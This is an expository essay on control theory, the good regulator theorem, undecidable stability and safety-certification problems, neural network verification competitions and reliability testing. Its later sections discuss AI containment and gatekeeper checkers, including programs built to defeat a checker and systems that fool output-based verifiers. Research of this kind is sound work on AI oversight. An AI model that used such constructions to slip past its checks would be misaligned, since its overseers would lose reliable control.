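The logistic map is a simple example. It repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *rx*(1 − *x*). When the setting *r* is 3.9, the values jump around between about 0.10 and 0.98, and an error of one part in a billion in the starting value typically ruins a forecast within about 50 steps. The map leaves one value in that range, 0.7436, unchanged, but this fixed point is unstable. If *x* is 0.01 too high, the deviation becomes about −0.019 after one step and 0.035 after two.

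Near the fixed point, a deviation *d* and a temporary change *q* in the setting lead to a new deviation of approximately

−1.9*d* + 0.1907*q*.

This is zero if *q* is about 9.97*d*. For a deviation of 0.01, the controller therefore raises *r* by about 0.0997 for one step. The formula is only approximate, so a deviation of about −0.0009 remains. A second correction, of about −0.0088, brings the deviation to within 0.00001 of zero.

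If the controller may change *r* by at most 0.1, it can act only when *x* is within about 0.01 of the fixed point. If the values of *x* were spread evenly over their range, about one in 44 would be close enough, so the wait would usually be some tens of steps. Halving the permitted change in *r* would roughly double the wait.

The controller uses only three numbers: the position of the fixed point, the factor −1.9 by which deviations grow, and the effect of the setting, 0.1907. An engineer can measure all three without knowing the equation, by observing where values nearly repeat, how fast neighbouring values separate, and how the fixed point moves when *r* changes slightly. For systems with more variables, Ott and colleagues explained how to obtain such numbers from a recording of a single quantity. There, the state usually approaches the cycle along some directions and leaves it along others,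 so the controller only has to move the state onto a direction along which it approaches.

Noise limits how reliably the method works. If random disturbances are always small enough, the system stays near the cycle indefinitely. In simulations with occasional larger disturbances, the system stayed near the cycle most of the time, but a disturbance sometimes knocked it away, and control could resume only once it returned.

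Later in 1990, physicists used this method on a real system, a metal ribbon that bends in a magnetic field. They had no equations for its motion, but by making small changes to one setting, they could make it repeat its movement every cycle or every two cycles, and switch between the two at will. Boccaletti et al. (2000) review this and other experiments, and note that a mathematical model is often unavailable in practice.

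One experiment in their review used no feedback. Microwaves produced chaotic waves in a magnetic crystal, and the researchers added an oscillation about a ten-thousandth as strong as the main magnetic field. They tried different frequencies until they found some that made the waves regular.

Small pushes can also shorten the waiting time. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, reported an experiment in which such pushes quickly steered a chaotic system to a chosen state. This worked because a small push has a large effect a few steps later.

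Ott and colleagues even suggest "purposely building chaotic dynamics into the system" when a machine has to serve several purposes. A chaotic machine has many different cycles that an operator could select, whereas a small change in a setting alters an ordinary repeating motion only slightly. An engineer might therefore choose a mechanism because its uncontrolled behaviour is unpredictable. The behaviour is easy to predict while the controller is working, though. The logistic map, for example, stays at 0.7436.

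### Whether every good controller is a model

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have shown that making a model is necessary rather than optional. If they were right, anyone who controls a system well has a model of it, whether or not they built one deliberately.

In the theorem, various situations occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to each one, and the situation and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are and is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same situation in the same way.

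The proof is short. Suppose one of the most successful regulators sometimes responds to the same situation in two different ways, which lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by using one of the two responses more often, so it was not among the most successful. All the responses it uses in a given situation must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it would do equally well using only one of them.

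A person who wants to stay dry must put up an umbrella on wet days, but on dry days it makes no difference whether they do. Tossing a coin on dry days works as well as any other rule, but it is not as simple as possible. Putting up the umbrella every day is as simple as possible, and under the theorem this behaviour counts as a "model" of the weather, even though the person never looks at the weather.

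Conant and Ashby admit that some of the best regulators are not models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. Their measure of success, the entropy of the outcome, is also odd, because a heating system that holds a room at exactly 40 °C achieves the best possible score of zero.

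Conant and Ashby's better argument against relying on feedback alone is that feedback acts only after something has gone wrong. They give the example of a cow in ice-cold air, whose nerves detect the cold at the skin and whose body produces more heat before its blood cools. A controller that acted only after the blood had cooled could not keep the temperature perfectly constant. But most specifications, such as a thermostat's, allow some variation.

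*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares their theorem with the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s. This principle states that a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. Suppose a steady draught cools a room by 1 degree an hour, and a controller adds heat equal to half the measured shortfall. The shortfall settles at 2 degrees, where the controller adds 1 degree an hour and offsets the draught. If the controller also keeps a running total of past shortfalls and adds heat in proportion to it, the temperature can settle only when the shortfall is zero. The total then stays constant, and the heat it produces cancels the draught. The running total acts as a model of a constant draught, but the controller needs no model of the walls or the furniture.

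Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that applies to every regulator but claims less. They call a system a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its surroundings stay within a chosen set of states for ever. An observer can always interpret such a regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates as it receives measurements. These beliefs may be trivial, as in a thermostat where "heater on" and "heater off" both mean only that the room is between 19 and 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer attributes the model to the regulator, and that another observer might attribute a different one.

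### World models in general agents

There is a stronger result for systems that can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions in surroundings with finitely many states. Each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability *P*. A goal may have up to *n* stages, and the agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They proved that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

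|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the agent does at least half as well as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 stages, a probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within 0.1. The error is at most 0.01 if the agent does equally well on goals of up to 10,001 stages.

The method gives the agent choices. For example, a door might open with an unknown probability each time a robot pushes it. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways: the door opens at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes, or it opens more than *k* times. The robot must commit to one of these with its first move, and a competent robot picks the more likely one. If it changes its choice when *k* is around 70, the probability is about 0.7.

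Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem did not strictly apply to these agents because they failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. Accuracy improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem does not cover a controller with a single fixed goal, such as a thermostat. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can perform perfectly on goals that depend only on its next step even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The main result assumes that the agent can fully observe its surroundings. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends it to agents that cannot.

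An agent that is good at many long tasks must contain a model of its surroundings, but this does not mean that an engineer can explain the agent. In the experiment, the recovered model was a table of 2,000 probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 20 next states) that described how the surroundings respond, but not how the agent calculated its choices. An engineer could use the table to work out what a good agent should do, but the agent itself might do something else. Richens and colleagues note that their proof does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

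A thermostat is the opposite case, because its designer can explain it completely but it contains at most a trivial model of the room. Landgrebe and Smith held that engineers need a predictive model before they can build something that meets requirements. Richens's theorem gives this claim little support, because the agent can learn its model during training without the engineer ever having had one.

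### Stability questions that no procedure can answer

Even with a complete mathematical model, an engineer may not be able to tell whether a system is stable. For example, suppose a system switches between two modes, each of which is linear and fully known. Its state is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*). One mode changes it to (2*y*, 0) and the other changes it to (0, 2*x*). If either mode acts twice in a row, the state becomes (0, 0), so each is stable on its own. But if they alternate, the state can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), with the nonzero number doubling at every step.

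When something outside the engineer's control chooses the modes, the engineer needs to know whether any sequence of choices could make the state grow without limit. *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proves that no procedure can answer this for every pair of linear modes, even when every number in them is a known fraction. *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1999) shows that questions about stability and controllability are undecidable or intractable for several simple kinds of nonlinear system, so the rank test for linear systems has no equally general counterpart for them.

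Many individual cases are easier. Suppose an engineer checks all 1,024 sequences of ten choices and finds that each one at least halves the size of any state. Longer sequences are made up of these shorter ones, so the state always shrinks to zero. If the engineer instead finds a sequence that enlarges some state by a fixed factor every time it repeats, the system is unstable. One of these two searches will eventually succeed unless the system's fastest long-run growth rate is exactly zero, so the undecidability comes entirely from these borderline systems.

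As with programs, an engineer can avoid the undecidable cases by rejecting any design that comes without a proof. But the search for a proof may still take too long, since even with only two options at each step there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 100 steps.

Testing repeating patterns of switches is not a reliable alternative. In *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov proved that there are pairs of modes, each acting on only two numbers, for which the state decays to zero under every repeating pattern but not under some pattern that never repeats.

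Controlling the switching may be easier than analysing it. In the example above, a guard that forces each mode to act at least twice before the next switch reduces every state to (0, 0), however the modes are chosen. The engineer doesn't need to know what the sequences prevented by the guard would do.

### What data cannot reveal

When the rules are unknown and the system is not linear, even unlimited recorded data may not be enough. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, studied a common way of analysing such systems. It looks for measurements that are multiplied by approximately the same number, λ, at each time step. A measurement that halves at each step has λ = 0.5, and complex values of λ describe oscillations. The set of all such numbers is the system's *spectrum*, which shows the rates at which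 its patterns grow, fade or repeat.

Colbrook and colleagues studied two classes of systems: continuous, reversible motions of a disk that preserve area, and smooth, reversible motions of a line segment. They proved that, for either class, no algorithm approaches the correct spectrum of every system as it receives more data. Any algorithm that makes random choices has at most a 50% chance of succeeding on some systems.

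The proof takes any proposed algorithm and constructs a system on which it fails. It alters the system's behaviour so that it still agrees with the data the algorithm has already used, but the correct answer changes. In the disk, the algorithm cannot determine when it has enough data to estimate long-run averages, and on the line segment, it cannot distinguish the system's temporary behaviour from its long-term behaviour.

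These results concern whole classes of systems, and Colbrook and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may work for a single known system. The results also concern the complete spectrum, which a controller may not need. For example, controlling the logistic map requires only three numbers measured near one point. The results matter more to an engineer who wants to predict how an unfamiliar system will behave in the long run without intervention.

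An algorithm can find the spectrum and bound its error if the engineer knows that the system preserves area or volume, and knows a limit on how far apart one step can move two neighbouring states. Without this knowledge, the engineer can still obtain the spectrum by increasing different kinds of data without limit, one after another, for instance first the number of observations and then the number of quantities measured. But no fixed rule specifies how much of each is enough, so the engineer never knows when to stop. Colbrook told the University of Cambridge that people commonly assume more data will eventually make learning work, but that this is often wrong.

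Colbrook and colleagues also applied their methods to satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. They used error estimates to separate 17 reliable values of λ from many false ones. One of the reliable values corresponded to a slow decline, concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas, with an average decay time of 233 months. For periods longer than a month, forecasts based on the reliable patterns were more accurate than those of a leading deep-learning model and a leading physical model. Training the program took less than a second on a laptop.

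The guarantees depend on these conditions, which a finite set of data cannot confirm. An engineer may observe many pairs of neighbouring states and still miss a pair that moves further apart than the assumed limit allows. The engineer therefore has to justify the limit in some other way, for example from the physics of the system.

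## Safety proofs that no checker can supply

An engineer who has the full text of a program does not depend on recordings of its behaviour, and can try to prove that the program is safe before running it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but engineers might manage with something weaker. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out which weaker checkers are possible. In the paper's setting, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper enforces one of three rules:

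- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program receives a secret bit, and the values it publishes are the same whether that bit is 0 or 1.
- Response: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.

The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must base each verdict on a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

### A puzzle followed by a forbidden act

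For any computation, such as a search for the solution to a puzzle, we can write a program that carries it out and then performs the forbidden operation. This program is safe if and only if the computation never ends. If every safe program had a certificate, we could solve the halting problem by running the computation while searching through all possible certificates. So some safe programs have no certificate, whatever kind the gatekeeper accepts.

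Every unsafe program has a proof that it is unsafe, namely the number of steps after which the forbidden operation occurs. A machine can check this proof by running the program for that many steps.

The rule about secrets is harder to enforce, because even violations may have no certificate. Suppose a program publishes a 0 at once if the secret bit is 0, but runs the computation first if the bit is 1. The program keeps the secret if the computation ends, but otherwise the 0 appears only when the bit is 0. A certificate for every violation would therefore again solve the halting problem. An observer waiting for the 0 cannot tell whether it is late or will never come. Another program publishes the secret bit once the computation ends. It keeps the secret only if the computation runs for ever, so some compliant programs have no certificate either.

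Similar constructions work for the response rule. A program that runs the computation and then answers breaks the rule only if the computation never ends. Another program receives a number *n*, runs the computation for *n* steps and answers only if the computation has not ended by then. This program obeys the rule only if the computation never ends.

| Rule | Violations with certificates | Compliant programs with certificates |
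|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | All | Not all |
| Publish the same values whatever the secret | Not all | Not all |
| Eventually answer every input | Not all | Not all |

These programs can be short and clear. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but nobody has proved it, so no gatekeeper can certify the program at present.

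Pérez-Acle proves that, for rules about visible behaviour, every program in a category can have a certificate only if a finite record of events is always enough to show that a program belongs there, whatever it does later. A finite record can show that a program is unsafe because it performed the forbidden operation, but not that a program will never perform it. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts. Such a rule is easier to certify because it demands less, and a program could publish the statement and still perform the forbidden operation.

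For any checker, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the checker fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the checker never approves an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only a little longer than the checker, by fewer than 950 characters for the four checkers that Pérez-Acle tried. Anyone who trusts the checker and follows this argument knows that the program is safe and can add it to a list of approved programs, but the extended checker then misses another safe program.

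### What a time limit costs

If programs may run for at most *T* steps, a gatekeeper can settle every question by running the program for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that must always be right cannot save time by reading the code instead. The proof adapts Hartmanis and Stearns's argument, in which a program runs the gatekeeper's own checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. To be right about this program, the checker needs *T* steps, up to a constant factor, so it is no faster than a trial run in an isolated test environment.

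The same argument applies to real computers, which have finite memory. For some programs with 100 bits of memory, a checker that is always correct needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps and about as much memory as the programs it checks.

Pérez-Acle ran eight checkers against programs written to defeat them. Only the checker that ran each program for the full time was ever right. The others included one that ran the program for half the time, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that tossed a coin.

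### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Suppose it must admit certain programs, must refuse all unsafe ones, and may admit or refuse the rest. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet these obligations if and only if some decidable list contains every program it must admit and no unsafe program.

Engineers already use lists of this kind. The Linux operating system's verifier admits small programs that extend the system's core only if it can prove them safe. In *proof-carrying code*, each program arrives with a proof of its own safety, and the recipient only has to check it. Both methods reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on every possible machine of a simple kind. A rule that admits only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three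 states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often tests miss unsafe behaviour in ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, each with 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. For programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, only two unsafe programs passed a 64-step test, and none passed a 128-step test.

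Longer tests did not help with one kind of error. Even when it ran for 4,096 steps, the confidentiality test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. All the wrongly rejected programs that Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless sequence of values for both secret bits, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

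So the obstacle hardly ever affects random programs, but a program written to defeat a particular checker always succeeds. Programs that people or AI systems write for a purpose are not random. Many contain deliberate delays, such as a task that runs at the end of each month, which a short test would miss. Pérez-Acle points out that a different mix of programs would give different error rates, and that the experiment does not measure how often AI agents write hostile programs.

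### The dispute over artificial intelligence

Pérez-Acle's program that solves a puzzle and then misbehaves comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They consider a machine that can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They call it containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to predict harm, and they show that this is impossible in general by describing a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. Predicting whether the program will do harm means predicting whether the computation ends.

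This definition of containment is very demanding, because the strategy must let every harmless action through. Most people would call a machine contained if it never harms anyone, even if its guards also block many harmless actions. The proof also assumes that the arbitrary computation is isolated from the outside world, so running it does no harm until someone connects it to a dangerous operation.

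*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar leap from the theorems of Gödel and Turing to the conclusion that sufficiently powerful AI models will be irreducible and unpredictable. But a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its owner can still predict what many of those programs will do.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that people could choose to build only machines restricted enough to be proved safe. They say that such restrictions work for tasks like scheduling trains, but not for the problems a superintelligence has to deal with, such as epidemics and climate change. The theorem does not support this claim about which machines will be useful.

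In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and recommend the restricted machines. They argue that engineers should start from components proved safe, combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, and make sure that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If its inputs have *L* bits, anyone can in principle try all 2ᴸ of them, though Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable.

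They also explain that the guarantee may not hold for a larger system built from the network. For example, an AI agent calls a language model repeatedly until the model signals that the task is finished, but nothing ensures that it ever will. They propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Melo and colleagues go too far in saying that guaranteed halting makes the other properties of a system decidable. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample, a program that receives a number *n*, runs some computation for *n* steps, and returns 1 if the computation has ended and 0 otherwise. It halts on every input. But it returns 0 for every *n* only if the computation never ends, and no procedure can determine that for every computation. A limit on input length is therefore just as important as a limit on running time. Melo and colleagues also say that a system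 can turn out to be unsafe even when its safety is decidable.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the finiteness of machines does not solve the problem. An engineer can check one finite configuration, but the guarantee must hold for every configuration the system might later have. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. A complete table of a halting run is a finite structure, so for any program we can write a logical statement that some finite structure satisfies if and only if the program halts. A procedure that decided all such statements would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

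The theorem is correct, but it concerns all possible statements, while an engineer needs to prove only one. Individual statements about structures of every finite size often have short proofs. For example, mathematicians can prove that column addition gives the right answer for numbers of any length. Melo and colleagues already accept that no general procedure exists, and propose choosing systems for which a proof is available.

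### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's other argument concerns systems that rewrite their own programs. A fixed rule turns each program into its next version, and a program is *stable* if both versions are safe or both are unsafe. For a broad class of rules and of definitions of "safe", Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can decide which programs are stable, and concludes that no procedure can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if we know that the present one is. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could then have a lasting certificate.

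This conclusion does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program has the desired property if it gives an output for every input. The rule keeps the program's output for the input 0 and makes the program run forever on all other inputs. Stability is undecidable here only because nobody can always tell whether the present program has the property. Once we know that it does, we can easily answer the question about the next version, which never has the property.

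For some rules, no checker can approve every safe change and no unsafe ones. A safe program might carry a puzzle in its data and turn into a program that tries to solve the puzzle and, if it succeeds, does something forbidden. To judge that change, a checker would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

But a system can do without such a checker if it accepts only changes that come with a proof:

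1. Engineers prove that the first version meets a specification.
2. Every proposed change must come with a certificate that the new version meets the same specification.
3. A checker that the changes cannot touch examines the certificate. If the certificate is wrong or missing, the system keeps its old version.

Every version that runs then meets the specification, because the first one does and each change preserves this. The system can keep changing indefinitely. Suppose the specification requires a controller's output to stay between 0 and 10. Each version calculates a number with some formula, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 10 with 10. The controller can adopt a new formula every day, and the same short proof will cover every version.

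Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem does not apply if the system may make only certain kinds of change, though this restriction reduces its capacity to improve itself. Gumbau Mezquita also considers requiring a proof before each change, but objects that there is no guarantee a new version can be certified. The system may therefore have to refuse safe and useful changes for lack of a proof. This limits its capability but does not make it unsafe, because a version without a proof never runs.

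The guarantee also depends on the axioms that the checker uses and on the hardware that runs it. Nor can the system freely replace the checker. To accept a new checker with the same axioms, the old one would need a proof that everything those axioms prove is true. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof, because the axioms would then prove their own consistency. People would have to approve the change on other grounds.

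Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI system supervising another must be as general as the system it supervises, so it would need a supervisor too, and so on without end. This may be true of a supervisor that has to judge any behaviour it meets. But checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one, so a small program that engineers can examine thoroughly can check proofs from a much more capable system.

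The paper also proves that a system can fool any verifier that judges it only by its outputs on a finite set of inputs. This result is a good reason to distrust tests of a system that keeps changing, but it doesn't apply to a proof based on the system's mechanism, such as the one for the thermostat.

It may still be possible to certify a particular system even though no checker works for every system. Every sound checker fails to approve some safe programs, but for any safe program there is a sound checker that approves it, such as one that approves that program and nothing else. Such a checker is useless unless someone has a reason to believe that the program is safe, and there may be no practical way to find one for a system that nobody designed with a proof in mind.

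### Proofs about fixed neural networks

Trained neural networks are the most important systems of that sort. Verifying a finished network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero is decidable but intractable. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) shows how to translate such a network and a specification into a logical formula that a known procedure can decide. For many specifications, the reason this is possible is simple. Each neuron is either "off", and outputs zero, or "on", and passes its total along unchanged. If we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to weighted sums, and standard methods can determine whether any input in that case breaks the specification. But the number of cases can double with each additional neuron.

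Nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, because networks can encode hard logic puzzles. One such puzzle is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". In the equivalent network, each variable is an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The condition above becomes a neuron that computes max(0, *y* − *x* − *z*). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Each variable also contributes a term *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is zero if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which can reach zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. So anyone who could quickly determine whether a network's output can reach zero could quickly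 solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

This network has only one layer of neurons and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with these restrictions, and that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness. As with the circuit and its warning lamp, unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no safety proof short enough to be practical.

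This kind of hardness result concerns the worst-case network. Engineers who want a universal guarantee have to consider the worst input to their network, but they can reject a network that takes too long to verify and train another. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) nevertheless treats this hardness as one of five proofs that safe and highly capable AI is impossible, because checking a powerful system could take longer than the age of the universe.

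### How a verifier finds a proof

Bollig gives the example of a small network that computes

max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y*) − max(0, −*y*).

Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the output must never exceed 1. A verifier first calculates limits for each neuron separately. The first two terms are at most 1 each, and the third subtracts nothing, so the output is at most 2. That limit is too high to prove the specification, so the verifier considers two cases. If the first neuron is off, the output is *y*, which is at most 1. If it is on, the output is *x* − *y* + *y* = *x*, which is also at most 1, so the specification holds in both cases.

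The formula computes the larger of *x* and *y*, but the proof doesn't use that fact. For a bigger network, a verifier may need to split thousands of neurons into cases, producing a long list of inequalities. A network can therefore have a universal guarantee even though nobody has a readable explanation of what its neurons do, though such an explanation might shorten the proof, as it did for the small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied.

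### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Eleven entered in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions, each about a network and a specification, and the time limit averaged under two and a half minutes per question.

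The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 specifications and found inputs that violated another 1,182. A simple program that one researcher entered for comparison settled 46%, so nearly half of the questions were fairly easy. The networks ranged in size from about 100 weights to 138 million. Verifiers can therefore answer many useful questions even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

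Most of the questions were narrow, though. A typical specification for an image network requires that small changes to one particular picture do not change its label. In one set of questions, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Some specifications cover everything a system might do, such as those for networks that help keep a controller within safe limits, but these networks have only a few thousand weights and at most six inputs.

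Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied six image networks trained this way. One labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network with the same design, intended for proofs covering changes of up to 8 steps, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the larger guarantee for 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these networks.

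Verifiers make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, while another leading program, NeuralSAT, gave 94. When a verifier reports that a specification fails, it must supply an input that violates the specification, and the organisers can run the network on that input. They have no such check when it reports that the specification holds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require certificates for these answers as well. Until then, users have to trust the verifier. This matters more now that AI tools write verifiers. Two researchers used the AI programming tool Claude Code to produce Vibecheck in two months, and it came second, settling 3,108 questions.

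Many verifiers produce proofs about exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation, so an input very close to the boundary may break the specification on one machine and meet it on another. The 2026 rules specified which software decides such cases. This makes the results repeatable but doesn't show what will happen on a customer's computer.

### What the specification leaves out

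A universal guarantee covers every permitted input, but only for the requirements that somebody wrote down. Bollig points out that nobody can specify exactly when a picture shows a dog, and that if we could, we would probably not need a neural network to recognise one. Engineers therefore verify properties that they can define, such as that small changes to a picture don't change its label, or that a loan decision doesn't depend on the applicant's gender. Neither property shows that the network's answers are correct, because a network that labels every picture "cat" has the first and one that refuses every loan has the second.

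Another set of competition questions concerns a network that classifies sentences and was meant to give the right answer however a person phrased a request. To define this, the designers altered the characters and words of each sentence, had a language model rewrite it, and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. A proof therefore covers many points that may not correspond to any sentence, and it may not cover a phrasing the designers didn't generate.

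Pérez-Acle's rule about secrets has a similar gap, because it compares the values that a program publishes but not their timing. If a program always publishes the same report, but does so quickly when the secret bit is 0 and slowly when it is 1, it obeys the rule. Anyone who times the program can still learn the secret.

Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a function that judges whether each output is acceptable, and they call defining this function the main difficulty in practice. Yao thinks this difficulty is insurmountable, because people use machine learning precisely because they cannot list all the rules a task requires, so they cannot list all the rules for doing it safely either. This is a strong argument against a complete specification of safe behaviour, but partial specifications can still be useful. An engineer who cannot define good driving can still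 require that a car's computer never apply the accelerator and the brake at the same time. The engineer may be able to prove that the computer meets this requirement, though the proof would not rule out other ways of causing an accident.

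## What testing alone can show about reliability

When engineers have neither an explanation of a system nor a proof that covers every input, they have to test it to find out how reliable it is. Tests can give a statistical guarantee whatever the mechanism is. But the lower the acceptable failure rate, the more tests it takes to demonstrate it, and the most dangerous failures may require more tests than any manufacturer could run.

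### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a certain value of *p* makes this chance less than 5%, a tester who has seen *n* successes can reject that value with 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

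After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The limit is the failure rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 successful tests support a limit of one failure in a thousand. If one of the trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if two fail, to about 6.3/*n*.

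The rule also applies to hours of operation, as long as the chance of failure is the same in every hour. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known target for critical systems, which allows a civil airliner fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. Large fleets make such a strict target reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulates about 10⁸ hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet over that time, and each aircraft has many such systems.

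By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a stricter target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights. They calculate that testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

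Testers can shorten the testing if the system is usually idle between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot shorten its testing in this way.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the standard's most demanding level, but recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

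### Finding and fixing faults

Most developers fix the fault behind each failure, and they could try to predict from the trend in failures how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to a program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as six faults were removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 faults were removed. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing, because it would hardly ever cause a failure.

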